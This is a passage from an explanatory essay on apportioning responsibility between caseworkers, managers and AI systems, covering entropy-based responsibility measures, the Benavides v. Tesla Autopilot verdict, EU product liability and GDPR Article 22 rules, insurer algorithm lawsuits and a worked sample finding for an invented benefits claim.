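In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) calculate the human contribution to a decision from how well the machine's output predicts it. The contribution is 0 if staff always do what the output recommends, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help to predict the decision at all.

They measure unpredictability as entropy, in bits. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is:

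H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The human's responsibility is the share of this unpredictability that remains once the output is known:

responsibility = H(decision, given the output) / H(decision)

Suppose an office's decisions are evenly divided between stopping and continuing payments, so the decision has an entropy of 1 bit. Staff follow the output 95% of the time, whichever way it points. For each output, the remaining entropy is H(0.05):

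H(0.05) = 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.29 bits

Dividing by 1 bit gives a responsibility score of about 0.29, even though staff depart from the output on only 5% of claims. If they followed the output 99% of the time, the score would be about 0.08.

The measure is useful for identifying human review that is only nominal. In their model of an automated weapon system, Douer and Meyer found that the human's responsibility was often low even when the human had major functions. They conclude that policies requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. They chose not to use the 1/(k + 1) formula for this purpose because it applies to one known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over many uncertain future cases.

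The score doesn't measure the quality of the human's contribution. A caseworker who overrides 5% of outputs at random gets the same 0.29 as one who overrides the 5% that are wrong. A caseworker who investigates every claim thoroughly and agrees with an accurate model 95% of the time would also score 0.29. Because a low score can reflect either sound independent judgment or deference to the model, an office would need to test caseworkers without the model to tell which it was.

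The choice of claims can also distort the score. If the office calculates it only from flagged claims and ignores the fraud scores, the system's output is always "flag" and can't help predict anything. The formula then gives staff a responsibility of 1, even if they clear only one flag in 100. The calculation also assumes that the behavior of staff and system doesn't change over time. A team that gradually becomes less careful doesn't meet this assumption, though the office can calculate separate scores for shorter periods. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) shows that researchers can calculate the score from people's observed decisions.

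None of this works for a single stoppage, because one decision has no frequencies to measure. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two other measures for past events. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank's chief executive resigned over the affair, and an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems. Douer and Meyer question whether ignoring a warning should always have such consequences, given how many false alarms fraud systems produce.

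The measure for information compares what a rational person would have concluded from all the evidence with what they would have concluded from the machine's information alone and from what the human found out independently. The closer the full conclusion is to the one based on the machine's information, the closer the human's contribution is to 0. A caseworker who could see only a total and a flag would score close to 0, because nearly all the information came from the system.

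The score for the action measures how reasonable the choice was, given the information available. The best option scores 1, and the others score lower the worse their expected results are. Suppose confirming the flag had an expected loss of 2 units and clearing it had an expected loss of 1. Confirming would score e⁻²/e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the office doubled the number of units it assigned to every loss, the same choice would score about 0.14. Somebody also has to decide how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful stoppage. That decision can change which option counts as best, and claimants and managers may well disagree about it.

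### The same stoppage under each method

The table applies the methods to claim 4471, with the illustrative figures used above.

| Method | The caseworker | The model or its provider | Value judgement that affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 | 1 | Which facts and alternatives to consider |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | 0.2 or 0.45 | Needs a separate assessment of the provider's staff | Whose beliefs to use, and how far effort excuses harm |
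| Shapley share | 44% of the added risk | 56% of the added risk | What counts as careful, whom to list, and who is assigned the interaction |
| Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's types | None, if they would have been right alone | Responsible, with the designers of the referral mechanism | That a human working alone is the right comparison |
| Audita | A cause; culpable if they breached a duty | A cause; culpable if it breached a duty | Who has which duties |
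| Douer and Meyer's entropy measure | 0.29 on average, with no result for this claim | No separate score | That independence from the output counts as responsibility, even when it leads to mistakes |

Several of these results are compatible. The caseworker can be decisive, contribute 44% of the added risk and still breach no duty. These results conflict only if someone treats each number as the caseworker's share of the blame. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's result is harder to reconcile with the others because it clears a caseworker who had the evidence and ignored it.

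The right method depends on what the office wants to decide. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is enough to identify who could have prevented the stoppage. Shapley shares suit dividing repair costs between the office and the provider, if both agreed to the rule beforehand. For a disciplinary hearing, the best model is Audita's separation of breach from causation, which the office can follow without installing the software. The entropy measure is better for comparing two designs for the review process than for judging the people who work in it.

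An investigator who tries every method and then picks one can produce almost any answer, so the office should choose the method, the list of parties and the standard of care before seeing the results. It should also publish how the answer changes under other reasonable choices. In the Shapley example, the caseworker's share of the 8 added points ranges from 1 to 6 depending only on who is assigned the interaction. If a jury has to assign the caseworker a percentage of fault, it should see that range as well as the 44%.

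## From a finding to legal and organisational consequences

Once an inquiry into claim 4471 is complete, someone has to decide who compensates the claimant and what happens to the caseworker and the system. The legal rules for compensation can assign responsibility differently from the inquiry.

### How the law divides a loss

To win a negligence claim, a person usually has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and caused them harm by doing so. The caseworker, the managers and the provider could all have been negligent about the same stoppage. Many courts would then compare their fault and assign each a percentage of it.

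Suppose a court values the claimant's loss at £10,000 and assigns 20% of the fault to the caseworker, 50% to the managers and 30% to the provider. Under a rule like the Florida statute *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), each party pays only its own percentage. If the provider has gone bankrupt, the claimant is £3,000 short. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays has to recover the others' shares from them.

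Most legal systems also make employers pay for the negligence of staff in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The office would therefore owe the caseworker's 20% as well as the managers' 50%. The split within that 70% matters a great deal to the caseworker, but it makes no difference to the claimant, and a court may never need to examine it closely. A claimant can also usually seek to restore stopped payments through a benefits appeal, which doesn't require anyone to be at fault.

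In product liability, the question is whether the product was defective. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests Florida courts use. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving out that design made the product unsafe. Under either test, a plaintiff can argue that a product is defective because of how it works with the person using it, which was the main argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

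### The crash in Key Largo and the missing data

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

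Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data from which engineers can reconstruct what the car detected. The victims' side began asking for crash data in May 2023, and Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete package. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found evidence that Tesla had held it on its servers all along. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the key files within minutes.

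The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company without a trial. She refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the snapshot, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. In *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, the website Electrek uses the later trial transcripts to argue that Tesla hid the data intentionally, as the plaintiffs had alleged.

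Both sides then relied on the recovered data. In a video made from it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. McGee had told police that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, if he had been watching. Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that an attentive driver had plenty of time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car never warned its driver the road was ending. Both descriptions can be true, so even an excellent record didn't settle who was responsible.

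Other evidence concerned what each party controlled. Claims Journal reported that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and was travelling 17 mph over the speed limit. He testified that he knew he was responsible for the car but had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, Alan Moore, testified that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, yet Autopilot neither disengaged nor warned McGee. Tesla chose this design, and McGee could not have changed it.

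### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims' side for an undisclosed sum, but Florida's statute lets a defendant ask the jury to count the fault of somebody outside the case. The compensatory damages came to $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its percentage:

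Tesla's compensatory damages = 0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury found Tesla a third at fault and ordered it to pay $42.57 million in compensatory damages, with $19.47 million going to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to almost $243 million. Tesla therefore had to pay nearly twice the victims' total compensatory damages, which included the share attributed to others.

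Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers are not liable for the harm reckless drivers cause. She refused in February 2026. *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Stempel, 2026) quotes her view that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report critical of the ruling, she thought the owner's manual contained something closer to instructions than warnings, and that McGee might not have known how little he should trust Autopilot.

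Tesla has appealed the judgment to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Its latest entry is dated 9 July 2026, when the Chamber, a business federation, filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages.

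The plaintiffs said the car should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber's main objection is that this is hindsight, because none of these measures was standard in 2019. It adds that Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance at all. The hindsight objection is strongest for automatic braking, which could have caused collisions by reacting to hazards that weren't there. It is weaker for restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, because the car already had the map data and US safety investigators had recommended such limits in 2017, two years before the crash.

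The punitive damages may be easier to challenge. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla would multiply only the 33% share that the jury assigned to it, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and would cut the award by more than $72 million.

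### What a jury percentage measures

The 33% is the jury's judgement of Tesla's share of the fault. It doesn't mean that Autopilot caused a third of the crash, or that there was a one-in-three chance that Tesla was to blame. On the plaintiffs' account, either party could have prevented the crash, McGee by looking up or Tesla by keeping Autopilot off that road. The jury compared how badly each had behaved and how much that behaviour mattered. The percentage doesn't show how much weight the jury gave to each consideration. It is also a different quantity from formal shares calculated from measured risks.

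The percentage also depends on which parties are listed, as a Shapley share does. If the jury had been asked about the authority that designed the junction, McGee's and Tesla's shares might have been smaller, even though their conduct was the same.

A small difference in the percentage of fault assigned to an injured person can decide whether they recover anything. In Florida, a person found more than 50% at fault for their own injury now recovers nothing in most negligence cases. A driver hurt in a similar crash today would get no money from Tesla if found 67% at fault, but half of their damages if found 50% at fault. A court can therefore find a manufacturer partly at fault and still leave the injured person with the whole loss. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers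 themselves, so the usual claim is much weaker than the one in this case.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises product liability law and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve others had drafts.

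Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include EU logging requirements. If the defect is established and typically causes such damage, the court presumes the causal link too. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

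The directive differs most from Florida in how it treats missing evidence. Bloom would not treat Autopilot as defective without proof that Tesla had acted in bad faith. Under the directive, the presumption follows from a failure to disclose, whatever the reason, which gives providers a strong incentive to find missing logs.

The directive also stops a manufacturer from reducing the compensation it owes an injured person because someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective diagnostic system injured a patient, its provider could not deduct 67% on the grounds that the doctor should have caught the error. It would have to pay in full and then try to recover a share from the doctor or the hospital.

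This would help the claimant in the benefits office little, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of private data, but not lost income alone. The claimant would have a case only if the stoppage also led to one of the listed harms, such as a diagnosed depressive illness.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal has limited effect on joint decisions because the proposal's introductory text excluded harm caused by a human who had taken an AI system's advice into account. The stated ground was that such harm was no harder to trace than any other, but the evidence on automation bias suggests otherwise.

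### When a human signature doesn't count

A claimant can also turn to data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Article 22 doesn't apply if the caseworker's confirmation counts as a real decision, but if the confirmation is a formality, the office may have been breaking the law on every claim.

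European data protection authorities say in their guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

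In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. It argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would be answerable under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not explain the score.

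The court didn't say what counts as "strongly". It relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. In the benefits office, caseworkers' responses to deliberately planted wrong flags would be better evidence than how often they clear flags. If caseworkers confirm most of the wrong flags as well as the right ones, and need a supervisor's signature to clear one, it is difficult to argue that they are making the decision.

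A finding against the office under Article 22 would also count in the caseworker's favour. A target of 200 flags a day makes it hard for the office to convince a regulator that its caseworkers exercise real judgement. The GDPR allows compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach, so a claimant who can't use the product rules may still receive some compensation.

### The disputes over US health insurers

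American patients have raised the same question about insurers' doctors. In March 2023 ProPublica used internal company records to report that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared procedures with diagnoses, and doctors could sign off refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures.

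Those figures are a news organisation's findings from documents, while the claim that Cigna broke its contracts with patients is an allegation. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue, but a judge at that stage assumes the patients' factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in November 2023, is more about whether reviewers were free to disagree with an AI system than about how much time they had. The company's nH Predict system estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says the system is a guide and doesn't decide coverage. The news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length.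 If that is accurate, staff could in principle depart from the predictions, but doing so often would make them miss their targets.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. The company's policy documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families can therefore try to prove that the company promised a human decision and didn't provide one, without having to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate.

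The families allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these refusals. They treat this figure, the best known in the case, as the system's error rate, but it may be too high because very few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to. A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This is better evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the algorithm. An independent review of randomly chosen refusals would measure the error rate more directly than either figure.

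### How jurors judge people who reject the model

Staff also have to consider how others will judge their decisions afterwards. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor who harmed a patient through a treatment decision made after receiving advice from an AI system. When the system advised standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it advised unusual care, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

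Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, presented more than 1,300 mock jurors with cases in which a radiologist missed a problem. The researchers varied whether an AI system had found it.

| Missed diagnosis | Sided with the patient when AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
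| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Some of this increase is reasonable, because if the AI found the bleed, the radiologist had a warning and the bleed was probably visible. But jurors see only the case in which the AI was right, and none of the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed. When the researchers told participants how often the system raised false alarms, fewer sided with the patient, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. Participants individually judged short written cases, so the percentages don't predict what a real jury would do after days of testimony.

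If an office investigates only cleared flags that turn out to be fraud, caseworkers will probably agree with the model to protect themselves. Suppose each caseworker receives 200 flags, half of them wrong. One who confirms all 200 will face no investigations but will wrongly stop 100 people's payments. A careful colleague who clears 95 of the wrong flags and 5 of the right ones will face five investigations. The office can reduce this pressure by investigating wrongful confirmations as seriously as wrongful clearances, and by putting the model's false-alarm rate in every case file.

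### Discipline, retraining, redesign or withdrawal

Disciplining a caseworker requires evidence about that individual, such as that they caught far fewer planted errors than colleagues with the same workload. The office should then find out why, and the reason may be carelessness. If colleagues missed just as many, disciplining user 17 would make the caseworker a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over, and the next claimant would face the same risk. Noticing the mismatch and confirming anyway is more serious than missing it.

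The severity of the penalty should depend on the person's conduct. Two caseworkers might each confirm a flag without reading the file, one on an eligible claimant and the other on a fraudster. Only the first will attract a complaint, but both did the same thing, so a manager who wouldn't discipline the second needs a good reason to discipline the first.

Retraining makes sense if peers who missed the error catch it after training on model 3.2. The office should test this with peers before paying for a course, because retraining is often chosen for being cheap and for implying that the staff were the problem. If a clearer screen raises the catch rate more than training does, the office should redesign the screen first.

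The office should withdraw the model's output if competent staff do worse with it than without it, as they did in the earlier comparison on 2,000 claims. It can suspend the output before anyone has established fault. Suspension will let through some fraud that the model would have caught, but the office can usually pursue an overpayment later, while an evicted family can't easily get its home back.

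All of this depends on hearing about errors that never become complaints. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents aren't covered. A similar scheme in the benefits office would let a caseworker write, "I confirmed three flags today without opening the wage records because I was behind." Caseworkers are unlikely to tell managers this if it leads to a disciplinary meeting.

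Critics of blame-free reporting object that careless staff can protect themselves by filing a report, and that claimants are entitled to more than the office learning from its mistakes. Confidential reports may also have to be disclosed in a lawsuit, so an office shouldn't promise secrecy that it can't guarantee. These objections justify limits on the protection. The office can promise not to use a report as evidence against the person who made it, but remain free to act on other evidence and exclude deliberate harm and repeated recklessness from this promise. It also has to correct the claims involved, pay any money owed, and tell the claimants.

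### A written finding for claim 4471

A written finding should let readers who disagree with it see exactly which part they dispute. The sample finding below uses the invented test results from earlier examples. It also assumes that user 17 caught 30% of planted errors, the same rate as colleagues, and that the office's data team ran the matching service.

| Part | Entry for claim 4471 |
|---|---|
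| Facts | An eligible claimant lost payments. The matching service attached wage record W-208, which belonged to another person with the same name. Model 3.2 flagged the claim at 0.81. User 17 entered "Eligible, but ask about the earnings", saw the flag, and confirmed it 25 seconds later. The log contains no opening of W-208. |
| Caseworker's control | Could open W-208 with one click and could clear the flag, with a written justification and a supervisor's signature. Had no training on model 3.2. |
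| Managers' control | Set the target of 200 flags a day, the override policy and the preselected "Confirm". Approved the screen. |
| Data team's control | Could require a matching date of birth before attaching a wage record. |
| Provider's control | Could make the model check for contradictory dates of birth. |
| Tests run | Replay: the score fell to 0.12 without W-208 and stayed at 0.81 when the date of birth was corrected. Planted errors: user 17 caught 15 of 50, colleagues 60 of 200. Blind review: 6 of 20 peers cleared the flag. Changed screen: the catch rate rose to 75%. |

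The conclusions need separate levels of confidence, because a single overall rating would hide the weak ones.

| Conclusion | Confidence | Alternative not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| W-208 produced the flag | High | None that fits the replay |
| The data team and the provider each missed a contradiction that they should have caught | Moderate | The contract may have made only one of them responsible for checking identity |
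| The flag changed user 17's decision | Moderate to high | User 17 may have decided on reflection that the earnings were enough |
| User 17 was no more careless than a typical colleague | Moderate | User 17 may have seen the mismatch and confirmed to avoid the paperwork |
| The screen and the managers' rules made the error much harder to catch or correct | High for the screen, moderate for the rules | The office has not tested the workload and the signature rule separately |

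The fourth conclusion does not clear user 17 completely. Opening the record took one click, and the caseworker's own note had raised the right question. The finding supports a conversation and training on model 3.2, but not a penalty. It gives no percentages of fault because they aren't needed for any of the decisions that follow from it.

The office should repay the claimant at once, withdraw the flag from debt recovery, and search for other claims with mismatched dates of birth. It should put the date of birth on the main screen, remove the preselected "Confirm", and make clearing a flag no harder than confirming one. The data team and the provider should each add an identity check, whatever the contract turns out to require. Before the finding becomes final, user 17, the managers, the data team, the provider and the claimant should each have a chance to correct it, and their replies should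 stay attached to it. The finding should list the evidence that would reopen it, such as a second log showing that user 17 did open W-208.
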